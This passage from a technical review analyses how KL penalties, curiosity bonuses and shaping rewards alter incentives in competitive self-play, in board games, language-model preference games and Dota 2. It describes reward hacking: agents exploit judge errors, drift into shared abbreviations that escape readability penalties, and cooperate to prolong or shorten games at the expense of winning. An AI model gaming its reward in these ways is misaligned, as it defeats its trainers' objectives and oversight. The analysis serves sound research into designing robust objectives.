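where π_t is the current policy and π_mag, the magnet, is a reference policy. The first penalty pulls the policy toward the magnet, and the second keeps each step small. The solution is

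π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_mag(a)^α · π_t(a)^β · e^(Q(a))]^(1/(α+β))

Ota and colleagues used this update with a uniform magnet in their board games. When the update stops changing the policy, π(a) is proportional to π_mag(a) · e^(Q(a)/α).

In a one-move game, R-NaD and piKL have a fixed point of the same form. Given the heads-heavy reference and a weight of 0.2, all three designs would bring Matching Pennies to p = 0.897 and q = 0.263. The designs differ in longer games. Under R-NaD, a move's value includes the log-ratio penalties on both players' later moves, so a player gains by leading its opponent into positions where good play departs from the reference. Magnetic mirror descent computes Q from the game's original rewards, so neither player gains from steering the other into such positions or from shortening the game to avoid penalties, although the magnet can still make an individual move worse.

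With a fixed magnet and a constant α above 0, magnetic mirror descent converges to a quantal response equilibrium, which generally differs from a Nash equilibrium. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* reports that methods of this family reach a Nash equilibrium if the magnet slowly follows the policy or α decreases. But Holeček and Lisý know of no proof of this for magnetic mirror descent itself.

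### Results from 2026

NashDreamer learns a model of the game from real play and then trains its policies largely on games generated by that model. It can use either R-NaD, with the opponent-subtracted reward, or magnetic mirror descent with a uniform magnet. Holeček and Lisý prove that the R-NaD version reaches a Nash equilibrium if the learned model reproduces the game's structure and stays fixed, and if the dynamics run exactly. None of these conditions holds fully in practice. In Leduc poker the model could not distinguish the possible deals of private cards, and with the default settings NashDreamer did worse than R-NaD alone.

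The researchers tested the policies in two larger games: 13-card Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and Battleship on a 5 × 5 board. They froze each policy and trained ten opponents against it in each seat. The table gives the best opponents' gains, summed over the two seats, after 30,000 training batches. Lower is better, and the figures are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Goofspiel | Battleship |
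|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| Magnetic mirror descent in NashDreamer | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| R-NaD in NashDreamer | 0.168 | 1.169 |

R-NaD does better in Goofspiel, and magnetic mirror descent does better in Battleship, although the runs vary widely. The results are also lower limits on how exploitable the agents are, since a stronger opponent might find further weaknesses. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players cannot see each other's marks, NashDreamer matched R-NaD's final result with about a quarter as many real moves.

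*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* also uses the opponent-subtracted reward, but for extra training during a game. The policy learned beforehand serves as the reference. If that policy has exploitability ε, meaning that best replies could gain ε against it, the new equilibrium's total divergence from it is at most ε/η. The paper also limits the new exploitability to

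ε + ‖R‖ · √(4ε/η)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the payoffs. With ε = 0.02, η = 0.2 and ‖R‖ = 1, the divergence is at most 0.1, but the second limit is 0.65, which allows a large loss of quality. The proofs treat a strategy as a plan for the whole game, whereas a neural network chooses probabilities separately at each decision.

Both limits require the reference to stay fixed, and experiments with Matching Pennies and Rock-Paper-Scissors show why. The extra training began after the opponent's hidden choice, which was assumed to follow the policy learned beforehand. The new policy stayed near equilibrium with a fixed reference, but with a moving one it drifted toward the best reply to the assumed choice, which a different opponent could exploit. A moving reference, which brings full self-play to equilibrium, can therefore do harm when only part of the game is left to play. In a larger Battleship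 game, a policy with extra training won over 80% of games against one without it.

*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies learning from a fixed set of recorded games. It defines one value for both players, as in entropy-regularised Markov games, but subtracts player 1's KL penalty from that value and adds player 2's. It calculates values backwards from the last step, so both penalties carry into the value of earlier moves, as they do in R-NaD.

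Chen and colleagues prove that with n recorded games the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, while earlier methods guaranteed only 1/√n. A hundred times as much data cuts the bound by a factor of about 100 instead of 10. The rate improves because the KL terms add curvature to the problem, which makes the loss from a wrong estimate proportional to the square of the estimation error. The records must cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium. They measure the error with the KL terms included, so the faster rate applies to the regularised game, not the original one.

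### Own-term and opponent-subtracted penalties compared

Perolat, Munos and colleagues derive decay rates for both an own-term penalty and an opponent-subtracted one, but their own-term penalty includes division by the opponent's and chance's probability. A trainer who penalizes each player for its own log-ratio without this division gets neither guarantee.

The NashDreamer table does not isolate the effect of the subtraction either, because R-NaD and magnetic mirror descent differ in where the KL term goes, whether the reference moves and how the policy is updated. DeepNash used only the subtracted form and piKL used only the own-term form, in different games and for different purposes. These results do not show how much the subtraction improves a trained agent's play.

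A direct experiment would vary only whether the opponent receives a player's KL penalty as a reward, keeping the reference schedule, penalty weight and learning algorithm the same. It would need a game whose length the players can influence.

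## KL penalties in language-model self-play

Language models can also play a preference game, in which both players answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The judge is usually a preference model trained on human choices between pairs of responses. If it prefers response y to response y′ with probability P(y ≻ y′), it prefers y′ with probability 1 − P(y ≻ y′), so the two players' outcome rewards always add up to 1.

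### The regularised preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a model toward the Nash equilibrium of this game, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. The more common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gives each response a separate score and trains the model to produce responses that score higher. Separate scores cannot represent cyclic preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In one of their examples, the combined preferences of three groups of people form such a cycle over three responses. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, RLHF settles on a single response, while the Nash equilibrium still gives all three nearly equal probability.

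A preference model is most reliable on responses like those it learned from, so Munos and colleagues add a KL penalty toward a reference policy μ with weight τ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π ‖ μ) + τ·KL(π′ ‖ μ)

One player chooses π to maximise this value and the other chooses π′ to minimise it. This is the opponent-subtracted form, so the game is constant-sum. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies its single equilibrium as a quantal response equilibrium, at which π(y) is proportional to μ(y)·e^(P(y ≻ π)/τ). *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives two more reasons for a KL term. The people who supply the preferences may be unrepresentative or make mistakes, and the penalty keeps the policy from always giving the same response.

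The training code leaves out the opponent's term. For a response y and a rival response y′, Munos and colleagues' update is

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ·log(π(y)/μ(y))]

The learner's objective includes only its own log-ratio. Neither seat reads the other's response before writing, so each KL penalty depends only on that seat's own policy. This makes the game strategically equivalent to the constant-sum one. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise defines a loss with only one seat's penalty. When a model plays itself, this loss is ½ + λ·KL for each seat, so the sum of the two losses changes as the model drifts from the reference policy, although the best replies stay the same.

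A prompt with two possible responses, one short and one detailed, shows what the equivalence leaves open. Suppose the judge prefers the detailed response 75% of the time and the reference policy gives it 10% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives it 57.5% of the time and pays a penalty of 0.069. If each seat pays only its own penalty, the returns are:

| | Seat 1: reference policy | Seat 1: equilibrium policy |
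|---|---|---|
| Seat 0: reference policy | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.381, 0.550 |
| Seat 0: equilibrium policy | 0.550, 0.381 | 0.431, 0.431 |

The KL-penalized game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both players would do better if they both stayed at the reference policy, but each gains by leaving it whatever the other does, so ordinary self-play moves the model away from it. If the code differentiated through both copies of the model, the win probability would always be ½ and contribute no gradient, so the KL term would pull the model back to the reference. Munos and colleagues avoid this by stopping the gradient at the opponent.

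They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, with a KL weight of τ = 0.008. A larger model, PaLM 2, preferred the self-play model's summaries to the starting model's 98.3% of the time. Their own algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a mixture of the current and reference policies. With a small share of the reference policy in the mixture, it beat plain self-play 59.2% of the time. Both runs used the same KL weight, so this comparison tests the choice of opponent, not the penalty.

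### RSPO and other measures of distance

*RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence in this game with a general measure of distance, R(π, μ). Any such measure passes the own-policy test, because the opponent's term, R(π′, μ), does not depend on π. The proof that training converges to the equilibrium uses the same fact to add the opponent's term to the equilibrium condition without changing that condition.

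The training loss is

[log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η·(P(y ≻ π_t) − ½)]² + λ·R(π, μ)

where π_t is the policy at the start of the update and η is a step size. Without the last term, this is the loss of SPPO, an earlier self-play method with no penalty for leaving the reference policy.

Tang and colleagues trained three models on about 60,000 prompts, with a small preference model as the judge. They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. These win rates are corrected for answer length:

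| Starting model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5% | 35.4% |
| LLaMA-8B | 38.8% | 43.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 50.5% | 51.8% |

The best regulariser for Mistral combined the usual KL(π ‖ μ) with its reverse, KL(μ ‖ π), while the usual KL alone was best for the other two models. Tang and colleagues tuned the choice and weight of the regulariser, which may account for some of the advantage. The gain for Gemma is small.

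The purpose of the penalty is clearer in longer training runs. When Tang and colleagues ran SPPO on Mistral for nine iterations, the model's win rate peaked at 29.2% in the third iteration and fell to 24.5% by the ninth, while its answers nearly doubled in length. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the model exploits the judge's errors. The gains from the penalty may not carry over to board games or word games, where an engine determines the winner.

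### Conversations of several turns

The own-policy argument depends on the seats writing separately. If they share a conversation, each message becomes context for the next reply and can change how far a good reply must depart from the reference policy.

Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, keep the seats apart even though each conversation has several turns. In their main experiment, a teacher model explains a topic to a student model whose policy is fixed. The teacher holds two separate conversations, and a preference model decides which was better. The method, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), applies the KL penalty to the whole conversation. This equals the sum of the divergences at the teacher's turns, averaged over the conversations that the teacher and student produce:

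KL(whole conversation) = E[KL at turn 1 + KL at turn 2 + … + KL at turn H]

The value of a reply also includes the penalties on later turns, so the teacher can learn to steer the conversation to reduce them. For example, it could end a lesson early, even if the lesson suffered. Ending early would not change the penalty in the rival conversation, which has its own student. The KL term is therefore an own-policy term even over many turns, and the game has the same best responses as a constant-sum game.

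Shani and colleagues report that an MTPO variant beat multi-turn RLHF in 71% of comparisons when the teacher had 770 million parameters and in 86% when it had 3 billion. If the student were also trained with a KL penalty, the own-policy argument would fail, because the teacher's messages would affect the student's penalty.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, train both sides of one conversation. Their method, SPAG, uses a game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker is given a secret word and tries to make the defender say it unknowingly. The defender wins if it announces a correct guess of the word and loses if its guess is wrong. The outcome reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 if nobody wins within the turn limit.

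In SPAG, a copy of the model plays a batch of games against itself, and the model then learns from the recorded games. The loss includes a KL penalty, with a weight of 0.2, on the model's distance from that copy. This restrains the model's replies in the recorded contexts but does not credit a message for making later penalties smaller. The copy is updated every round, so the penalty does not hold the model near its starting point. Cheng and colleagues use a separate loss on ordinary instruction data to preserve general language ability.

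After three rounds of self-play, LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 52.6. Further training on instruction data alone raised it to 51.2. A KL weight near 0.2 gave the best benchmark results, but these results do not show how the weight affected play.

| Method | Do the seats share a conversation? | Where the KL term acts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback, RSPO | No | Each seat's single response | Harmless |
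| MTPO | No | All turns of a seat's own conversation | Harmless |
| SPAG | Yes | The loss, in recorded contexts | No credit for steering |
| KL in the reward over a whole shared game | Yes | All of a seat's turns, in contexts the opponent helps create | Shared |

Self-RedTeam and Language Self-Play, in which one seat writes a prompt for the other to answer, also let one seat choose the other's context.

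### How large the penalty can get

A penalty on a whole response grows with its length. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, show that without discounting, the divergence of a complete response equals the expected sum of its token-level divergences. The cost of a response is therefore

weight × number of tokens × average divergence per token

With a penalty weight of 0.01, for example, a 400-token response that diverges by 0.05 nats per token diverges by 20 nats in total and incurs a penalty of 0.2. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and a 66–34 choice diverges from an even one by about 0.05 nats.) Over five such turns the penalty reaches 1.0, which equals the difference between a draw and a win when a win earns 1. If the code averages over tokens instead of summing, the penalty for one response is only 0.0005.

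Published weights allow a rough check on these figures. A player that copies the reference policy incurs no penalty, so at an equilibrium a player's penalty cannot exceed the improvement in its outcome over playing the reference policy. In a preference game, the equilibrium policy wins half the time against itself, and the reference policy might never win against it, so the penalty is at most 0.5. In a game scored from −1 to 1 between evenly matched players, the penalty is at most 1.

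| Setting | KL weight | Largest divergence worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | 0.008 | 62.5 nats per response |
| MTPO, lowest weight chosen | 0.0025 | 200 nats per conversation |
| MTPO, highest weight chosen | 0.01 | 50 nats per conversation |
| The illustrative game | 0.01 | 100 nats per game |

The 20 nats per turn in the illustration are well below the limit for Munos and colleagues' single responses. For MTPO's conversations of about ten turns, the limits are 5 to 20 nats per turn, so the illustration is at the top of that range. Its five-turn total of 100 nats is also the most that evenly matched seats would incur in the illustrative game, so it is best read as an upper limit. Readers cannot tell from a penalty weight alone how far a model drifted in training.

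KL weights from different methods are not always comparable. RSPO's λ was between 0.1 and 1, but its loss multiplies the win probability by η, so λ does not express the penalty in units of win probability. SPAG's weight of 0.2 applies to the KL divergence from a recent copy of the model, and that divergence is small at the start of each round. If a trainer moved SPAG's penalty into the reward at the same weight, a divergence of five nats over a game would lower the reward by as much as the difference between a win and a draw.

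### What both seats could gain

Suppose two seats share a conversation and each seat's reward includes its own KL penalty for the whole game. Both seats then have an incentive to keep the exchange short. For example, suppose they have four turns left, with a penalty of 0.2 for each turn if they play well, and a seat that writes like the reference policy is certain to lose. One seat has a 55% chance of winning and the other 45%.

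| | Leading seat | Trailing seat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw now | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play on | 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7 | −0.1 − 0.8 = −0.9 | −1.6 |

Both do better with the draw. Without the penalty, the leading seat would play on.

Under this formula, a player already using its best reply has no reason to lose on purpose, because it could write like the reference model instead, incur no further penalty and do no worse than lose. During training, though, an update compares an action with what the current policy would do next. If the policy's later replies incur large penalties and rarely win, the update can favour giving up before the model has learned to write those replies with smaller penalties. In Adversarial Taboo, a defender could give up in one message by guessing wrong.

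Ending a game also incurs a KL penalty. If the reference policy would make the guess that ends the game only 1% of the time, a policy that always makes it diverges by log 100, or 4.6 nats, and the penalty is 0.046 at a weight of 0.01. That is small compared with the penalty for several long replies, but the penalty for a more unusual ending could be large enough to remove the incentive to end the game.

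Both seats can also reduce their KL penalties by moving to subjects where good play resembles the reference policy. For example, good replies might diverge from the reference by 0.01 nats per token in small talk and 0.05 in an exchange of cryptic clues. Over four turns of 400 tokens, small talk would then reduce each seat's penalty by 0.64. A seat could lower its chance of winning by up to 32 percentage points to change the subject without reducing its expected total reward. Its opponent would gain from both the smaller penalty and the higher chance of winning.

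The reward that Brown and colleagues use encourages this kind of steering, because the reward for choosing a token includes the divergence in the state that follows it.

The reference policy is also conditioned on the conversation. Once the seats have used an unusual abbreviation a few times, a reference language model is likely to assign it a higher probability, so the abbreviation's log-ratio falls. Early uses would then reduce the penalty on later ones for both seats. A penalty meant to keep the language readable could therefore apply mainly to the start of a drift. This is a prediction from how language models use context, and the experiments above do not test it.

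### Changes in length during training

Cheng and colleagues found that SPAG's players came to win with less communication, which looks like the shared interest in short games. But SPAG's KL term is in the loss, and the outcome reward already favours quick wins. SPAG divides the reward for a win among the winner's messages, giving later ones more. By the paper's formula, the only message in a one-turn win receives 0.56, while each message in a five-turn win receives between 0.11 and 0.27. Cheng and colleagues say this design encourages players to interact less.

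In RSPO, a heavier penalty on KL(π ‖ μ) made responses longer, while a heavier penalty on KL(μ ‖ π) made them shorter. A KL penalty need not shorten text, possibly because a response that ends where the reference would have continued is penalized for its ending token. Each RSPO response stands alone, so these lengths do not show what two players would do if they could end a conversation together.

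## Curiosity and other exploration bonuses

Entropy bonuses and KL penalties depend on a policy's action probabilities, while exploration bonuses depend on the positions a game reaches. The opponent helps determine those positions from the first move.

### How the bonuses work

A curiosity bonus pays a seat for the errors of a separate network, the predictor. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, define the bonus as

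r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

where x_t is the agent's observation at step t, a_t is its action, and φ is a network that condenses an image into a short list of numbers. The bonus is large when the predictor gave the next observation a low probability. If the predicted probabilities follow a bell curve of fixed width, the formula reduces to the squared error given earlier, apart from constants. Condensing the image helps because errors on raw pixels may come mostly from small, irrelevant details. In Burda and colleagues' tests, pixels did badly in every environment, while a φ with random, frozen weights did surprisingly well.

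Count-based bonuses equal 1/n or 1/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state, and need no predictor. In large games most states occur at most once, so exact counts are a poor measure of how familiar a position is. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (RND; Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) instead uses the error of a predictor trained to reproduce the output of a fixed random network on the current observation. This error falls as the predictor trains on similar observations.

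A diversity bonus rewards a policy for differing from other policies. *Diversifying AI* (2023), for example, trained a team of chess players and rewarded most of them for placing their pieces, on average, differently from their most similar teammate.

### The opponent as a source of surprise

If a seat's predictor receives the position and the seat's own move but not the opponent's reply, its average surprise is at best the entropy of what happens next. In a board game without dice or hidden pieces, that is the entropy of the opponent's policy. A curiosity bonus with weight β therefore adds an average of β·H(π_opponent) to the seat's reward per reply, even after the predictor has learned everything it can.

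At the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player's surprise is log 2 = 0.693 per round, however long training lasts. In a single-round game, a bonus for this surprise doesn't change the players' incentives, because neither can affect its own bonus. In a game of many turns, either player can increase its bonus by prolonging the game or by steering toward positions where the opponent has many reasonable replies. The extra turns also increase the opponent's bonus, which makes the bonus a shared term.

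### Two curious paddles

Burda and colleagues trained curiosity-driven agents in 54 environments, and their main experiments used no game reward. The agents learned to play several Atari games this way, but in some of them the opponent was a program with a fixed strategy. To find out how much that opponent contributed, they used curiosity to train both sides in two-player Pong, where a side scores when the other misses the ball.

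One network controlled both paddles through shared early layers and separate output layers, so it chose from all combinations of their actions. Scores mean little when one agent plays both sides, so Burda and colleagues measured episode length instead. Rallies grew longer during training until they broke the emulator, which began cycling through random background colours and stopped responding to the paddles. Burda and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to play Pong purely by curiosity on both sides.

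The agent had certainly learned to return the ball. But a player wins at Pong by making the other side miss, and two cooperating players would also produce long rallies. The paper's appendix supports the view that the agent was prolonging rallies. In ordinary Pong against the built-in opponent, episodes grew longer while the score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues write that the agent maximises bounces rather than reward.

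The experiment is weak evidence about competitive self-play, mainly because no zero-sum reward opposed the bonus. The result therefore does not show how long the rallies would have been if missing the ball had lost a point. One network also chose both paddles' actions jointly, so cooperation required no coordination between separate learners. The bonus formula gives the predictor the chosen action. If that was the joint action, the surprise came from the ball and the picture rather than from either paddle's actions.

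Burda and colleagues also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode. The bonuses therefore continued after a missed ball, but play returned to a familiar starting position, where the agent could expect less surprise. When training does mark the end of a game, the bonuses stop there, which gives both players a stronger reason to prolong the game.

### The noisy television

A curiosity bonus can also reward an agent for seeking out noise. Burda and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms, where the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the room furthest from its start. The agent never found the goal without curiosity, but usually learned to reach it every time with curiosity. They then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, although in long runs the agent sometimes still learned to reach the goal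 consistently.

The earlier game experiments had not shown this problem, but the later RND study did. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a curiosity bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The environment sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, so the predictor could never reliably predict whether the next step would cross the boundary. This agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 with RND and 2,497 with no bonus.

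*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes uncertainty that more experience can remove from uncertainty that it cannot. An opponent produces both. Its habits can be learned, but good play in many games is deliberately random, and hidden cards keep even a predictable opponent's next move uncertain. A predictor therefore keeps making errors against such an opponent throughout the game, as it would with a noisy television.

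Researchers disagree about whether RND solves this. Burda and colleagues argue that it avoids the problem because its target is a fixed function of the observation, with no randomness to predict. Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) found in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise* that RND still performed poorly in noisy environments, where random events can keep producing observations that the predictor has not seen before. In their idealised model of RND, the agent visits each state in proportion to e^h, where h is the entropy of what it observes there. It would visit a room whose screen shows ten equally likely pictures ten times as often as a room with a blank wall. By the same reasoning, an opponent's random moves can keep leading to unfamiliar boards even if the predictor never has to guess the moves.

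Fickinger and colleagues turned surprise into a zero-sum reward. Two policies take turns controlling one body. The first gains reward equal to the surprise that the second experiences on its turn, and the second loses the same amount. The two policies therefore have no shared incentive to watch a noisy television. The method has no outcome reward, however, so it does not show how well subtracting surprise in this way works alongside one.

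### When prolonging play beats winning

In the earlier nine-move example, playing on lowers the leader's expected outcome from 1 to 0.8. An exploration bonus b per turn outweighs that loss when 9b > 0.2, so b has to exceed about 0.022. For n turns and a winning probability P, the condition is the same as for entropy, with b as the payment per turn:

n · b > 2(1 − P)

Over fifty turns, a bonus of just over 0.004 is enough at P = 0.9. If the leader is certain to win either way, any positive bonus is enough.

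Suppose each turn initially gives the agent a bonus of 0.07 for novelty and 0.03 for the opponent's unpredictable replies. The second amount corresponds to ten equally likely replies at a weight of 0.013. The novelty bonus fades with training, but the bonus for unpredictable replies remains.

| Stage of training | Novelty per turn | Surprise from replies per turn | Value of playing on | Leader's better choice |
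|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.07 | 0.03 | 1.70 | Play on |
| Positions mostly familiar | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.16 | Play on |
| Positions fully familiar | 0 | 0.03 | 1.07 | Play on |
| Opponent half as unpredictable | 0 | 0.015 | 0.935 | Win now |

With the same bonuses, the trailing seat in the third row gets −0.53 from playing on instead of −1 from losing at once.

### Does a fading bonus solve the problem?

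Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, give both players a bonus, b, for uncertainty. One player maximises an upper estimate of the game's value, Q + b, while the other minimises a lower estimate, Q − b. The second player's payoff is therefore −Q + b, and the two payoffs sum to 2b, so the algorithm must solve a general-sum game at each step even though the original game is zero-sum. In games where the players take turns, each step involves only one player's bonus.

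The bonus b shrinks as data accumulate. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), which uses the same kind of estimates, notes that the upper and lower values eventually become very close, so the solution approaches an equilibrium of the zero-sum game. These bonuses measure uncertainty about an action's average value. That uncertainty shrinks with experience even if the opponent plays at random, whereas prediction error does not.

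A count-based bonus also fades, but separately for each state. Suppose a nine-turn delay earns a bonus of 0.1/√k per turn the k-th time the leader uses it. The total, 0.9/√k, exceeds 0.2 for the first 20 games, after which winning is better. But if each player has ten possible moves on each of nine turns, there are 10^18 ways to play the delay, and most of the later positions never recur, so their bonuses don't fade. A neural predictor treats similar positions alike, so its bonus should fade sooner, though how soon depends on the game.

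Self-play can also renew the bonus, because the opponent's policy changes with every update and the predictor has to learn its new behavior. Rescaling can renew it too. In both of their studies, Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary. If that estimate follows recent games closely, it shrinks along with the bonus, and dividing by it restores the bonus to its former size.

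Bonus-seeking can persist late in training even without an opponent. Once the RND agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous situations stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. Close escapes from defeat in a competitive game could stay novel for the same reason.

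The RND study contains a partial remedy, which is to estimate future game rewards and future bonuses separately. The bonus estimate can then continue past the end of a game, while the game-reward estimate stops there. A player that is ahead can win and still collect bonuses in the next game, so it loses only the difference between the bonuses available in the two games. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained this way explored more rooms, with similar scores. In self-play, a player would still have some reason to delay winning whenever familiar openings offer smaller bonuses than the current position.

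### Exploration bonuses alongside a reward for winning

Competition already encourages exploration, which may be why few projects add an exploration bonus. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents to play hide-and-seek and observed six phases of strategy, including building shelters and using ramps to get into them. They suggest that competition may work better in complex environments than curiosity-like rewards.

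*Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues, 2025) adds an RND bonus to TiZero, a self-play method for 11-a-side football. The original reward, mostly ±1 per goal, is zero-sum between the teams, but the bonus is not, because it isn't subtracted from the other team's reward. The bonus had a weight of 0.0001 and started after 700 rounds of data collection.

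With the bonus, training took 13.3% less time per stage on average. The bonus's effect on the number of stages passed was less clear. Agents without it passed more stages against recent opponents (an average of 1.0, compared with 0.5), but only agents with it passed any against older opponents that the policy had struggled to beat. In test matches against a scripted opponent, agents with the bonus took 0.11 shots per match, compared with 0.66 without it. Baghi and colleagues emphasise that a larger share of those shots scored, but 0.11 per match is only five or six shots in 50 matches.

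The experiment gives little evidence that a team took fewer shots because it was trying less to score. Results varied widely between runs, and full matches lasted 3,000 steps whatever the score, so neither team could prolong them. The opponents were mostly saved earlier versions, which could not learn to cooperate. If the prediction error averaged 1 per step, the bonus would total 0.3 over a match, less than a third of the reward for a goal.

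Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, use the bonus only when training new policies. Each player keeps a pool of policies. A new policy trains against a fixed mixture of opponents and receives a bonus for reaching situations that the existing policies rarely produce. A table of the original game payoffs then determines how much weight each policy gets. A policy that prolongs games without winning them can therefore enter the pool, but its bonuses do not increase its weight.

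*Diversifying AI* limits the bonus in another way. Each player's reward is

(1 − λ) · diversity reward + λ · game result

and the diversity reward contains the factor 1 − (d/ℓ)³, where d is the distance to the most similar teammate and ℓ is a target. The reward reaches zero at the target and reverses beyond it. It counts only on the player's own moves, though the opponent still influences which positions arise.

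The strongest player in the team of ten was the one that received no diversity reward. Against a standard AlphaZero trained on the same number of games, it had a win rate of 54.25%, an advantage of 29.6 Elo points (the usual chess rating scale). Choosing a suitable team member for each opening raised the advantage to 50.3 points. *Diversifying AI* attributes the team's strength partly to more varied training games. A player can apparently benefit from other players' exploration without receiving the diversity reward.

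### Language models

Novelty is harder to define for text. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) notes that counts do not suit the large set of possible answers, and that curiosity and RND require extra networks. It computes a bonus from the model's internal states instead. Another method rewards perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that a model can raise this score by writing incoherent text.

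Recent language-model self-play uses exploration and diversity terms, but not in win-or-lose games. In *G-Zero* (2026), one side writes questions and the other learns from answering them. An exploration reward based on BLEU, a measure of word overlap, pushes the question writer toward material the other has not yet learned. *R-Diverse* (2026) adds a penalty to keep self-play training for reasoning diverse, and measures diversity by the skills involved rather than by wording alone.

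Li and colleagues get variety by using many different win-or-lose games. GAMESMITH generated 26 new games and expanded its collection to 336 variants. Training a 4-billion-parameter model on a larger model's play raised its average score on 13 benchmarks from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play then raised it to 64.9. The gains grew with the number of game families.

No published experiment appears to add a curiosity bonus to win-or-lose self-play between language models. If a trainer rewarded perplexity in a shared conversation, a player could earn the bonus by writing nonsense, without any help from its opponent. The nonsense might also raise the opponent's bonus by making the opponent's next reply less predictable.

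## Dense shaping rewards

Dense shaping rewards events that the trainer already believes are useful, such as collecting gold or destroying a tower, whereas exploration bonuses reward anything new, whether or not it helps to win. Dense shaping becomes a shared term if both players can cause these events without hindering each other.

### Why trainers reward intermediate events

In the computer game Dota 2, two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, during which OpenAI's agents took some 20,000 actions. Most of these had little effect on their own, so the result alone gave the agents little guidance about any one action.

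OpenAI (2018) tested how much the intermediate rewards helped in the one-on-one version of the game. Its bot normally earned rewards for kills and for last hits (killing blows on computer-controlled soldiers called creeps). Rewarding only wins and losses was enough to train a bot to semi-professional level, but training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. That bot reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, a scale calculated from game results, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-on-one bot.

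The five-player game gave a similar result. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019. In a small-scale experiment, agents trained without intermediate rewards reached a rating of 155, well above a hand-written program's 100, but needed far more data than agents with the usual rewards. They played the opening less well and learned to coordinate fights later in the game. The comparison is inexact because the agents without intermediate rewards also had a planning horizon of an hour instead of three minutes.

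These are all the rewards that OpenAI Five used, before the adjustments described below. A team reward goes to all five heroes, and a solo reward goes to one.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Hero dies | −1 | Solo |
| Courier, which carries items, dies | −2 | Team |
| Experience gained, per point | 0.002 | Solo |
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | Solo |
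| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | 0.0006 | Solo |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | Solo |
| Change in mana (energy for spells), as a fraction of the maximum | 0.75 | Solo |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Solo |
| Last hit | −0.16 | Solo |
| Deny (killing a friendly creep before the enemy can) | 0.15 | Solo |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives a hero | 5 | Team |
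| Change in health of the ancient, the building that decides the game | 5 | Team |
| Unlocking stronger "mega" creeps | 4 | Team |
| Towers, tiers 1 to 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5, 2.25 | Team |
| Shrine | 2.25 | Team |
| Barracks | 6 | Team |
| Each second outside the assigned part of the map | −0.15 | Solo |

Some of these weights offset others. Killing an enemy hero has a weight of −0.6 because the gold and experience from the kill already earn a large reward. The team set the weights at the start of the project, based on its knowledge of the game, and changed them little afterwards.

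### Collecting gold in peace

With these weights, two teams can both do well by leaving each other alone. Suppose the leading team can win now, or both teams can spend ten minutes collecting gold undisturbed and then fight. Each hero collects 400 gold a minute, which earns it 10 × 400 × 0.006 = 24. The delay gives the other team time to recover, so the leading team then wins with probability 0.9. Ignoring discounting, the returns for one hero on each team are:

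| | Leading hero | Trailing hero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win now | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Collect gold, then fight | 4.5 + 24 = 28.5 | 0.5 + 24 = 24.5 | 53 |
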